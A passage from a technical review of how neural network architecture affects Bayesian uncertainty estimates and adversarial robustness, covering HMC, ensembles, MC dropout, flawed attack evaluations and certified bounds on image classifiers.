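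The sampling budget makes this plausible for the larger networks. HMC ran for 1,000 warm-up steps at every size, then took 1,000 draws for 20 units and 2,000 for the wider layers, although the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold. HMC's coverage also worsened as the layers widened. However, theory predicts that the exact posterior's predictions stabilize with increasing width when the prior variance scales with width, as it did here.

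Sheinkman and Wade ran HMC from ten different starting points on the smallest network, a ReLU network with 20 units, and averaged the results. Error and coverage barely changed, which suggests that the runs had not stayed at peaks with different predictions. If they had, averaging would have widened the intervals.

A different explanation is the prior on the noise level, which strongly favours values near zero. Suppose the network fits the true curve and only the noise remains to be estimated from the 500 points. If the figures in the paper are standard deviations, the true noise is 0.25 and the prior has a scale of 0.001, which makes the most probable estimate only 0.07. If they are variances, the true standard deviation is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.43, so the prior does little harm. A model that badly underestimates the noise treats scattered points as precise measurements, so even its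 exact posterior has intervals that are too narrow.

Mean-field inference used the same prior, so its better coverage could come from underestimating the noise and overestimating the variance of the weights, two errors that cancel. Coverage compares a model with the truth, so it cannot show which method is closer to the exact posterior. Repeating the test with a broader noise prior and much longer HMC runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

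### The "epistemic uncertainty hole"

Researchers can use ensembles and MC dropout to test image classifiers that are too large for HMC. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the number of training images and the width of fully connected networks with two hidden layers. They measured mutual information with ensembles of ten networks and with 30 passes of MC dropout at a rate of 0.5.

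They expected more uncertainty in wider networks, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty instead fell as the networks widened, with both methods, while accuracy did not drop. This contradicts their expectation more clearly than it contradicts the theory of exact inference, which does not predict that uncertainty rises steadily with width.

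On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for wide networks trained on little data, where it should have been highest. This is the "hole" of the title. In an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks, uncertainty rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand, then began to fall. With very few images, it was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so it was little help in detecting errors.

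To test detection, Fellaji and Pennerath used house numbers as unfamiliar inputs for the CIFAR-10 networks and clothing images for the MNIST networks. Unfamiliar images got higher average uncertainty throughout the MNIST tests, although the gap narrowed in wider ensembles. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in two regions:

- Wide networks with little training data, where the hole lies.
- Narrow networks with a lot of training data. These were rightly certain about familiar images but even more certain about house numbers, and the researchers had no explanation.

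Wide networks trained on plenty of data detected house numbers well, so whether extra width harms detection depends on the amount of data.

Overfitting may be part of the cause. In experiments with several image architectures, *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) found that small training sets made networks overconfident and their epistemic uncertainty falsely low, and that this uncertainty then jumped at around 2,000 to 10,000 images. But overconfidence can explain low mutual information only if the members also make similar predictions, since confident members that disagree produce a high value. Short training is another possible cause. Fellaji and Pennerath trained all their networks on a given dataset for the same number of passes through the training set, so a set a hundred times smaller meant roughly a hundred times fewer steps. Members that have learned little and give every class a similar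 probability also have low mutual information.

### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed that a wide network behaves like an ensemble in itself. The argument starts from real ensembles:

1. Train many networks from independent random starts and divide them into groups of M.
2. Average the predictions within each group, and treat each group as one member of a larger ensemble.
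3. As M grows, every group's average approaches the average over all possible training runs.
4. The groups then make the same prediction, so the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of group approaches zero.

The disagreement does not disappear but moves inside the groups:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Suppose half of all networks predict (0.9, 0.1) for some input and half predict (0.1, 0.9). The mutual information across individual networks is 0.368. If we average the predictions within many random groups of 4 networks, the mutual information across the group averages is about 0.087, and with groups of 16 it is about 0.020. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but someone who sees only the group averages would conclude that the model is nearly certain.

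Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The text describes them as Wide ResNet-28-1, a narrow residual network of depth 28, although a figure caption calls them ResNet-50. The groupings ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers collapsed and the AUROC slowly declined. Larger groups also meant fewer groups, which exaggerates the collapse. With S groups, the measured disagreement is about (S − 1)/S of its value for a very large number of groups, or 96% for 24 groups and 50% for two.

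The argument about real ensembles has been proven mathematically, and Kirsch found the same collapse in ensembles of random forests, which contain no neural networks. That it extends to width is only a hypothesis. A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, which might average out differences in the same way, but units in one network train together and depend on each other, so the proof for independent networks does not carry over.

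Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in a single wide network trained on MNIST by learning ten masks, each of which kept only some of the network's rows and columns of weights. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from one another while still classifying the training images correctly. The resulting sub-models had nearly as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained full-width networks. This shows that one wide network contains sub-models that disagree, but because the search was designed to find different sub-models, it does not show that the full network had been averaging these particular ones. The sub-models' averaged prediction was also worse than the original network's entropy at detecting unfamiliar images.

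Kirsch also split up large pretrained image networks without any masks. Such networks usually average their features over the whole image before classifying it, and removing that step gives a separate prediction for each region. Disagreement between regions helped with rejecting uncertain cases in some networks, but the results varied with the network and the score. A ResNet-152 divided into 49 regions had a worse calibration error than the original. Two regions can also disagree because only one contains the object, rather than because of uncertainty about the weights.

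### Infinitely wide networks still disagree

In support of the hypothesis, Kirsch argues that infinitely wide networks of the same architecture all learn the same function, whatever their random starting weights, so an ensemble of them would have no disagreement at all. The paper cited for this shows otherwise. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived the output of a very wide network after full training with squared loss:

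f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the random function the network computes before training, and X and y are the training inputs and labels. The kernel Θ describes how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. As width grows, Θ becomes the same for every random initialization, but f₀ still varies. Training cancels f₀ exactly at the training inputs but only partly elsewhere, so the trained networks agree on the training inputs and differ on other inputs.

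With one training input x₁, the variance that remains at a new input x is

1 + r² − 2rk

if f₀ has variance 1 everywhere, k is the correlation between its values at x and x₁, and r is Θ(x, x₁) divided by Θ(x₁, x₁). At the training input itself, r and k are both 1 and the variance is zero. For r = k = 0.5 it is 0.75, and for an unrelated input it is 1. Lee and colleagues found that this theory accurately described the spread across ensembles of networks with finite width. Infinite width would remove the disagreement only under a further condition, such as starting every network with an output of zero.

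The theory may still be compatible with Kirsch's experiments, because those networks were classifiers trained with a different loss. That loss keeps falling as the gap between the outputs for the correct and incorrect classes grows, while the random remainder could stay about the same size. If the remainder shifts a gap of 2 by one unit in either direction, the probability of the favoured class varies from 0.73 to 0.95. If the gap is 10, the same shift varies the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.99998. Mutual information could then shrink even though the networks have not learned the same function.

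How much an ensemble's members disagree also depends on choices unrelated to the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves for a simple model that an ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the exact posterior variance, where α is the scale of the random starting weights and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. If α is a tenth of τ, the ensemble's variance is 1% of the correct value. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles, finding that they capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, and that this seems to be the larger part. Both results imply that changing the architecture can change an ensemble's disagreement by changing how training behaves.

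### Size and ranking of uncertainty

Kirsch's width test on MNIST seems to contradict itself, because uncertainty shrank while detection improved slightly. The smallest network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, or about 53,000 parameters. The largest was 128 times as wide and had about 40 million. Each result comes from an ensemble of ten, with clothing images as the unfamiliar inputs:

| Relative width | Accuracy | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
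|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

There is no contradiction, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two familiar images score 0.02 and 0.10 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.08 and 0.30. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in three of the four familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If a wider network gives the familiar images 0.005 and 0.03 and the unfamiliar ones 0.04 and 0.12, every score falls by at least half, but the AUROC rises to 1.

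Something similar happened in Kirsch's test. Average mutual information fell by 76% on digits and by 52% on clothing, so the ratio of clothing uncertainty to digit uncertainty rose from about 6 to more than 11. Fellaji and Pennerath found on CIFAR-10 that the ranking can also fail, so it may not hold on data harder than MNIST.

The ranking of the uncertainty estimates matters when a system refuses a fixed share of its cases, or when a researcher picks the most uncertain examples to label next. Their size matters when a fixed threshold triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 0.15, the average clothing image would set off the alarm in Kirsch's narrowest ensemble but not in the widest, so one would have to choose a threshold for each architecture before comparing them on such tasks. Size also matters for error bars and predicted probabilities, since averaging networks that already agree does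 not correct their overconfidence.

Mutual information did slightly worse than total entropy at every width in Kirsch's test, although it is supposed to isolate the kind of uncertainty that unfamiliar inputs cause. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) suggests a possible reason. When aleatoric uncertainty is low, some values of epistemic uncertainty are impossible, so the two measures depend on each other. For example, in an ensemble of ten networks that are each completely certain, the mutual information is zero if all predict the same class and 0.325 if one predicts a different class, with no possible value in between. An architecture that makes each member more confident can therefore change the epistemic score through this dependence alone.

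### When lower uncertainty is justified

If a larger network makes fewer avoidable errors, its uncertainty ought to fall. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this with groups of language models of similar size. They split the avoidable part of a model's prediction error in two:

avoidable error of an average member = part that averaging removes + part that all members share

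The first part reflects disagreement. The second is invisible to the ensemble, because members that make the same mistake do not disagree about it.

Disagreement between ensemble members and the error they shared both shrank as models grew, but disagreement shrank more slowly. It was proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, depending on the model family, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by 17% to 37%. The same increase reduced the shared error by about 32% to 53%. Ensembles of larger models therefore showed less uncertainty, but that uncertainty accounted for a larger share of their members' error. The exact shares depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text is in principle, which nobody can measure directly.

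In Kirsch's MNIST results, by contrast, the error rate fell by only a quarter from the narrowest to the widest ensemble, from 2.0% to 1.5%, while mutual information fell by three quarters. Error rate is a cruder measure than the one Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used, but the gap suggests that better knowledge does not explain the whole drop in mutual information.

Ensemble members can also agree too much without being especially large. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph neural networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even on shifted data where their errors grew. On such data, averaging their predictions improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%.

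The training method can even reverse a trend in uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty usually fell as Rosso and colleagues added training data, but it rose when they combined MC dropout with an optimizer that seeks weights around which the loss changes little. In their comparison of model sizes, they trained the variational networks for 200 epochs and the dropout networks for 400, with different optimizers, so the contrast between rising and flat uncertainty does not isolate the effect of the approximation. They call this experiment preliminary.

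### What determines the spread of MC dropout

For MC dropout, a simple model shows how architecture enters the uncertainty directly. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analysed a network whose output is the sum of K weights, each switched off with probability p. If the training labels have mean ȳ and all weights reach the same value, minimizing the squared error gives

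weight = ȳ / (K(1 − p) + p)

variance of the output = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

The formula contains neither the number of training examples nor the noise in their labels. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 weights and labels averaging 10, once with a standard deviation of 1 and once with 10:

| Dropout rate | Predicted variance | Measured, low label noise | Measured, high label noise |
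|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplied the measured variance by more than three. Making the labels ten times as noisy raised it by less than a third, an increase the researchers attribute to sampling.

In this model, reducing the number of weights from 500 to 50 increases the predicted variance about tenfold, to 0.495, at a dropout rate of 0.2. Dropout uncertainty shrinks with width, even when the data stay the same, because training spreads the same output over more weights. The variance also grows with the square of the mean label, so labels that average 20 rather than 10 give four times the variance, even if their scatter is identical.

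Verdoja and Kyrki found related effects in a fully connected network with several layers and non-linear activations. On data whose average output was constant, the network learned to set its weights to zero and store that constant in the final layer's bias, the one number dropout could not switch off. Its uncertainty vanished, even though the data were visibly noisy. When they removed this bias, the uncertainty returned at a level that depended on the dropout rate. They suggest not applying dropout to the final layers when outputs vary widely, because later non-linear layers can weaken the link between an output's size and its uncertainty.

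The number of layers with active dropout can matter even more. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* tested several dropout settings on the same trained networks, so nothing else differed. On one set of DNA sequences, dropout in a single layer gave a typical standard deviation of 0.00002 in the predicted probability, and exactly zero for a tenth of the sequences. Dropout in all layers at a rate of 0.25 gave 0.0035. Raising the rate to 0.5 gave 0.16 and left the model uncertain about every sequence. Yet accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 94.4%, so it is a poor guide to whether the dropout setting is sensible.

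These results complicate any comparison of depth. Adding layers with dropout adds sources of randomness, while adding layers without it changes the share of the network that is random. Shortcuts also complicate comparisons because they can bypass dropout. Rosso and colleagues placed dropout after the convolutional blocks in their ResNets but between the two convolutions inside each residual unit in their Wide ResNets. A difference in uncertainty between these architectures could therefore come from dropout placement rather than width.

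The spread may also fail to grow away from the training data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network on small problems. The other two methods became less certain away from the training data, while MC dropout gave roughly the same uncertainty everywhere. Some of the information may be in the shape of the spread, which a score based on variance alone would miss. In the wide trained networks of Sicking and colleagues, the inputs to units in the last hidden layer had heavier tails for test images than for training images, and heavier still for blends of two images.

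### Sampling in larger networks

Approximate samplers make it possible to compare standard image architectures without relying only on dropout or ensembles. Vadera, Li and colleagues, in *URSABench* (2022), used stochastic gradient HMC, which computes each step from a small batch of training data and skips the usual correction for errors in the simulation. They tuned each method separately for each architecture. Their "robustness" score measures the detection of unfamiliar images, not resistance to attacks, and these are its AUROC values:

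| Training data and method | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient HMC | 0.765 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-100, stochastic gradient HMC | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-100, MC dropout | 0.776 | 0.730 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary network | 0.764 | 0.776 |

The Wide ResNet did better than ResNet-50 with sampling and as an ordinary network, but worse with MC dropout. On CIFAR-10, both architectures detected unfamiliar images slightly less well with sampling than as ordinary networks, so the Wide ResNet's advantage there does not seem to come from Bayesian averaging.

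The comparison has limits. Vadera and colleagues ran these tests on a small device whose memory held 49 samples of ResNet-50 but only 12 of the Wide ResNet, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. Both networks have residual connections, and they differ in both depth and width. Still, a researcher who used only MC dropout would have recommended a different architecture from one who used only sampling.

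## Attacks on Bayesian networks of different architectures

Gal and Smith remarked that ResNet-50 seemed more robust than VGG13, based on two experiments with MC dropout. In both, the network classified images as cats or dogs, and a detector flagged an image as attacked if its mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, was high. The two experiments differ in much more than architecture, and later work found serious errors in one of them.

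### The 2018 comparison

Smith and Gal took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new fully connected layer. They left the convolutions without dropout. Gal and Smith retrained a version of VGG13 with fewer units in its fully connected layers. They placed dropout before every convolution and learned the dropout rates during training.

The experiments used up to three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which is a variant of PGD, and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which follows a running average of past gradients. The setups compare as follows:

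| | VGG13 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 13 | 50 |
| Residual connections | No | Yes |
| Starting point | Retrained variant | Pretrained, with a new last layer |
| Dropout | Before every convolution, rates learned | Before the last layer, rate 0.5 |
| Attack | FGSM or MIM | FGSM, BIM and MIM |
| Budget | 0.2 | 5 and 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Detection AUROC | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.73 |

If the pixel values for VGG13 ran from 0 to 1, its budget was 51/255, about five times the larger budget for ResNet-50.

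The text on the VGG13 experiment gives the attack as FGSM, but the caption of its results table gives it as MIM. The comparison with ResNet-50 depends on which is correct, because ResNet-50's AUROC varied widely by attack. It was 0.73 and 0.71 under BIM at the two budgets, 0.66 at both under MIM, and 0.56 and 0.53 under FGSM. If the VGG13 figure is for MIM, ResNet-50 was slightly better at detection, though it was tested with a smaller budget. If the figure is for FGSM, VGG13 was better even though its budget was larger. An ensemble of five VGG13 networks reached 0.77, higher than any ResNet-50 result.

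Dropout also did not make ResNet-50's labels harder to change. At the smaller budget, BIM changed the label of 90% of images when dropout was on at prediction time and 76% when it was off, using the same weights. The other attacks showed the same pattern at both budgets. Smith and Gal nevertheless concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones.

### How to attack an averaged prediction

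A Bayesian network's prediction is an average over posterior samples, so the attack should raise the loss of that average. If sample s gives the true label a probability pₛ, and gₛ is the gradient of that sample's own loss, the two obvious ways to combine the gradients are:

gradient of the loss of the mean = Σ (pₛ / Σp) · gₛ

mean of the gradients = (1/S) Σ gₛ

The first gives more weight to samples that still favour the true label, which are the ones the attacker needs to change. The second weights all samples equally. Samples that are already wrong can then dominate it, because they give the true label a low probability, which makes the loss gradient large.

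Here is an example with two classes, two posterior samples and one pixel:

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Change in that probability per unit of brightness | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Gradient of the sample's loss | 0.67 | −2.5 |

The averaged probability is 0.51, so the network is barely correct. The mean of the gradients is −0.92, so an attacker who follows it darkens the pixel. The gradient of the loss of the mean is 0.29, so an attacker who follows it brightens the pixel. If the probabilities change linearly, brightening the pixel by 0.1 lowers the average to 0.495 and the network errs. Darkening it by the same amount raises the average to 0.525, so using the wrong formula, the mean of the gradients, makes the network more confident in the right answer.

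An attack that uses a single random sample for each gradient is also weak. In the example, the gradient would point the wrong way whenever the attacker drew sample B. Gal and Smith drew a new HMC sample for each gradient when they used MIM to attack a small network that classified handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.2, the attack changed the predicted labels of 32% of images for the HMC network and 97% for an ordinary one. Momentum combines the gradients from successive samples, but the result is closer to the mean of the gradients than to the gradient of the mean prediction's loss. Some of the HMC network's apparent robustness may therefore be due to the weakness of the attack.

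### Errors that make a network look robust

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness and found other errors that weaken attacks or distort the test.

Softmax turns a network's final sums into probabilities. Standard attack software is designed to take those sums and apply softmax itself. A Bayesian network averages probabilities after softmax, so the software applies softmax a second time. With ten classes, a completely certain prediction then becomes a probability of only e/(e + 9) = 0.23. The loss can only range from 1.46 to 2.46, and its gradient may point in a poor direction. With only two classes, the second softmax shrinks the gradient without changing its sign, so it harms a sign-based attack only if the gradient rounds to zero.

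Even with one softmax, rounding can make the gradient vanish when the sums are very large, as it can in overconfident ordinary networks. Feng and colleagues divided the sums by 100 while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the unmodified network. If the correct class leads by 200, the division reduces the lead to 2 and restores a usable gradient.

Batch normalisation, a common component of residual networks, can leak information about which images an attacker has altered. During training, it rescales each feature using the mean and spread of the current group of images, but at test time it should use stored values. Smith and Gal's code left the whole network in training mode, which kept dropout on but also made batch normalisation use the current group's values. They evaluated clean, noisy and attacked images in separate groups, so an image's score could depend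 on the group it came from.

These errors can affect some architectures more than others. A network without batch normalisation cannot leak group statistics, and an architecture that produces larger sums is more likely to have vanishing gradients. The same faulty code can therefore make one architecture appear more robust than another.

Feng and colleagues recommend seven checks:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
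2. Make sure that softmax is applied only once.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, but keep dropout and other random components on.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack, since they should not vanish.
5. Increase the budget to see whether the network can fail. If it does, look for uninformative gradients. If it remains robust, attack an ordinary network built from the posterior's parameters or from a few fixed samples.
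6. If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
7. Adapt the attack to the system. If the system refuses uncertain inputs, attack the uncertainty as well as the label.

### What the corrected attacks found

Feng and colleagues first re-examined the image experiments of Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues, which accompanied the theorem that input gradients vanish in ideal Bayesian networks. The code averaged gradients instead of predictions, applied softmax twice and produced zero gradients for many images. These are the robust accuracies on MNIST before and after the corrections:

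| Inference | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean-field | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Mean-field | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

In the reported figures, PGD appeared weaker than the one-step attack, which was a warning sign. The HMC network's reported accuracy under attack was also about as high as the 95.9% that Feng and colleagues measured on clean images. Their criticism concerns the experiments and does not affect the theorem.

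A training penalty that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 also failed to protect a fully connected Bayesian network. The original test used one random sample per gradient and steps so large that they pushed every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range. At a budget of 0.3, correcting the attack reduced robust accuracy from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to 0.04% under PGD.

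For ResNet-50, the worst error was in the noisy images that served as unattacked examples. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This removed most of the picture and made the noisy images look alike, and the network assigned them very low epistemic uncertainty. The detector's AUROC therefore partly reflected how well it separated attacked images from these damaged ones. If half of the unattacked images were noisy and all of them had lower uncertainty than every attacked image, a detector that could not tell attacked images from clean ones would still reach an AUROC of 0.75. The low AUROC under FGSM suggests that the real effect was less extreme, but the error could still produce a figure like the reported 0.73.

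After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, ResNet-50's detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Under a ten-step attack that targeted only the predicted label, accuracy on the remaining cases stayed flat or fell as more of the uncertain cases were rejected. A stronger attack first caused misclassifications with dropout off, then took 40 steps to lower the network's uncertainty with dropout on. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

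The 2018 contrast is therefore not good evidence that residual connections help. Feng and colleagues did not re-run the VGG13 experiment, so its AUROC of 0.63 remains unchecked. Gal and Smith followed the ResNet-50 paper's experimental setup and may have repeated some of its errors. A fair test would have to attack both networks with the same corrected code.

### A plain network and ResNet-18 under the same attacks

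Feng and colleagues also trained new networks with two architectures. One was a plain network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, called the CNN below. The other was ResNet-18. They used MC dropout, mean-field inference and function-space variational inference, which fits the approximation by comparing the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. They also trained ordinary versions. These are some of the robust accuracies, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST:

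| Data and inference | CNN, FGSM | ResNet-18, FGSM | CNN, PGD | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, function-space | 41.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, mean-field | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space | 23.9% | 28.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean-field | 14.0% | 16.9% | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MC dropout | 18.5% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 34.7% | 11.1% | 8.0% | 4.6% |

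Under FGSM, the architectures can differ greatly, but which one does better varies. With function-space inference, the CNN leads by 35 points on MNIST and trails by 4 on Fashion-MNIST. When the loss is sharply curved, FGSM's single large step can miss adversarial examples that several smaller steps would find. PGD found such examples for nearly every digit that the CNN had classified correctly under FGSM, so its 42% accuracy reflects the weakness of the attack.

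The table omits the MC dropout results on MNIST because they seem to contain a copying error and can't support a comparison of the architectures. Both architectures have the same FGSM accuracy (10.19%) and standard deviation (1.51). Under PGD, accuracy is 0.52% for the CNN and 5.20% for ResNet-18, again with identical standard deviations.

PGD creates a different problem, known as a floor effect. When every network scores close to zero, the test cannot show how much they differ. Suppose the smallest change that fools network A is spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.10 across images, and for network B between 0.04 and 0.20. B withstands changes twice as large, but the scores depend on the budget:

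| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 62.5% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.30, the two networks look identical. The MNIST results under PGD are close to this case, so they show that both architectures fail at the standard budget but not that the two are equally robust.

On Fashion-MNIST, the CNN is slightly more accurate under PGD with every inference method, by 0.9 to 3.4 points, and these differences exceed the reported standard deviations. But all the accuracies are below the 10% expected from random guessing, and Feng and colleagues did not tune their attacks to reach zero. The differences may partly reflect how close the attack came to finishing its search on each network.

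Smaller budgets avoid the floor but give noisier results. Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks at a range of budgets while varying the prior, learning rate, weight decay and number of training passes. At small budgets, robust accuracy varied substantially with these choices and with the random seed. They found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks in either architecture. An effect of architecture would also have to be distinguishable from this variation.

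The two architectures were also trained differently. On MNIST, the CNNs were trained for 200 epochs and the ResNet-18 networks for 10. For function-space inference, the CNN's learning rate and prior variance were ten times those of the ResNet-18. The 35-point FGSM gap could therefore come from training as well as from architecture.

The architectures differed greatly under random noise alone, without any attack. Feng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to half of the MNIST test images. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the predictions that the networks did not refuse, averaged over many refusal rates, so lower scores are better. The CNNs scored between 0.00 and 0.10. ResNet-18 scored 0.59 with function-space inference, 1.09 with mean-field inference and 2.34 with MC dropout. On Fashion-MNIST, with weaker noise, all the scores were between 0.05 and 0.15.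 ResNet-18 was trained briefly on MNIST, which may explain much of the gap there, but the test at least shows differences that do not appear under PGD.

### The HMC results

Only the CNN has results for HMC. With HMC, its accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.3% to 21.4% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD, so samples meant to approach the exact posterior did not keep the predicted labels correct.

HMC detected attacks better than the other Bayesian methods. Under an attack on both the label and the uncertainty, it scored 60% on the test with equal numbers of clean and attacked digits, while the others scored between 18% and 27%. Random refusals score 50% on this test. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 41%, worse than random but still better than the others. Better inference therefore preserved some useful uncertainty on MNIST, and attacking only an approximate method might wrongly suggest that the architecture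 cannot provide any.

Attacks can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar to a network. When Feng and colleagues altered clothing images to lower the uncertainty of networks trained on digits, the score for separating clothing from digits fell from 84% to 47% under HMC and to between 15% and 20% under the other Bayesian methods. A network that separates familiar from unfamiliar images well in an ordinary test may fail when someone alters the unfamiliar ones.

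The HMC run is a rough reference for the exact posterior. According to the paper's appendix, each new sample took 20 steps of size 0.001. If the weights moved at the usual unit speed, each changed by only about 0.02 between samples, so the 100 samples the run kept may all have come from a small part of the posterior.

It is also unclear whether HMC used the same CNN as the other methods. Feng and colleagues put its size at 100,000 parameters, but the layout in the appendix has more than 400,000 for images of this size. The accuracy is also about 96% in the appendix but 99.3% in the main results. They leave open how robust larger networks would be under HMC, so the results don't show whether residual connections would help under near-exact inference.

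### DenseNet compared with VGG

In an earlier experiment for *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Uchendu, Menart and colleagues (2021) varied both the architecture and the use of Bayesian inference by training ordinary and variational versions of VGG16 and DenseNet121. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, placed side by side rather than added together as in residual connections.

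On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian DenseNet was more robust than the Bayesian VGG and both ordinary networks. Uchendu and colleagues concluded that dense connections make a network more robust and that Bayesian inference amplifies this advantage. To test for amplification, one would compare two differences:

(Bayesian DenseNet − ordinary DenseNet) − (Bayesian VGG − ordinary VGG)

If Bayesian inference raised robust accuracy by 10 points in DenseNet and 4 in VGG, for example, the difference between the gains would be 6 points. Uchendu and colleagues present their results as curves and do not report this difference or a measure of variation across training runs.

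The design also has several confounders. DenseNet121 is much deeper than VGG16. The Bayesian VGG came from another group's code and used a different optimiser from the other networks. The researchers report that the choice of optimiser affected the results, so a difference between the two Bayesian networks could come from their training.

The attacks may also have been too weak. Uchendu and colleagues describe the ordinary networks as performing reasonably under attack on CIFAR-10, but a strong attack at the usual budget should reduce their accuracy to almost zero. They also used expectation over transformation, an attack that can average over a network's randomness, but they describe it as averaging over transformed versions of the image, such as slightly tilted ones. So it is unclear whether the attack targeted the loss of the averaged Bayesian prediction.

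Feng and colleagues could not check the experiment because its code was not public. Its design is useful for separating the effects of architecture from those of Bayesian inference, but its results are weak evidence about either.

### Certified bounds by width and depth

Since a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, certification tries to prove that no change within the budget can succeed. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a method that works with ranges of both inputs and weights:

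1. Take the range of values that each pixel can have within the budget.
2. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a small range around each weight.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could produce, layer by layer.
4. If every possible output gives the right label, count the whole range of weights as safe.
5. Repeat for other weights and add up the posterior probability of the safe ranges, allowing for any overlap.

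The total is a lower limit on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is robust at that input. A related calculation gives an upper limit, and another pair of limits applies to the averaged prediction.

For each input, one can then find the largest budget that is certainly safe and the smallest that is certainly unsafe. The true limit lies between them. Wicker and colleagues calculated these budgets for fully connected networks of various widths and depths on MNIST. The gap grew with width and with depth. The certainly unsafe budget rose sharply with depth, while the certainly safe budget was more stable.

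This does not mean that deeper networks resist larger attacks. The calculation becomes less precise as it handles more units and layers. Suppose two units both pass on an input x that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. A method that tracks only each unit's range allows the first to be 0.6 while the second is 0.4, and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. If the next unit adds up 100 such differences, the range becomes −20 to 20, and the next layer starts from this inflated range.

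Wider networks also have more weights to cover. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number of samples needed for a given precision grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Using the same number of samples for every architecture therefore gives larger networks looser bounds.

Certified results can still rank two architectures if their ranges do not overlap. If the true limit is between 0.05 and 0.08 for one network and between 0.09 and 0.20 for another, the second network is more robust. If the second network's range is instead 0.05 to 0.30, the ranking is unknown.

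Whether certification succeeds can depend more on training than on architecture. Wicker and colleagues trained a Bayesian convolutional network to 98% accuracy on a two-class set of traffic signs but could not certify any image they tested. When they trained for robustness, accuracy fell to 72%, but they could certify 54% of images as correctly classified at a budget of 2/255.

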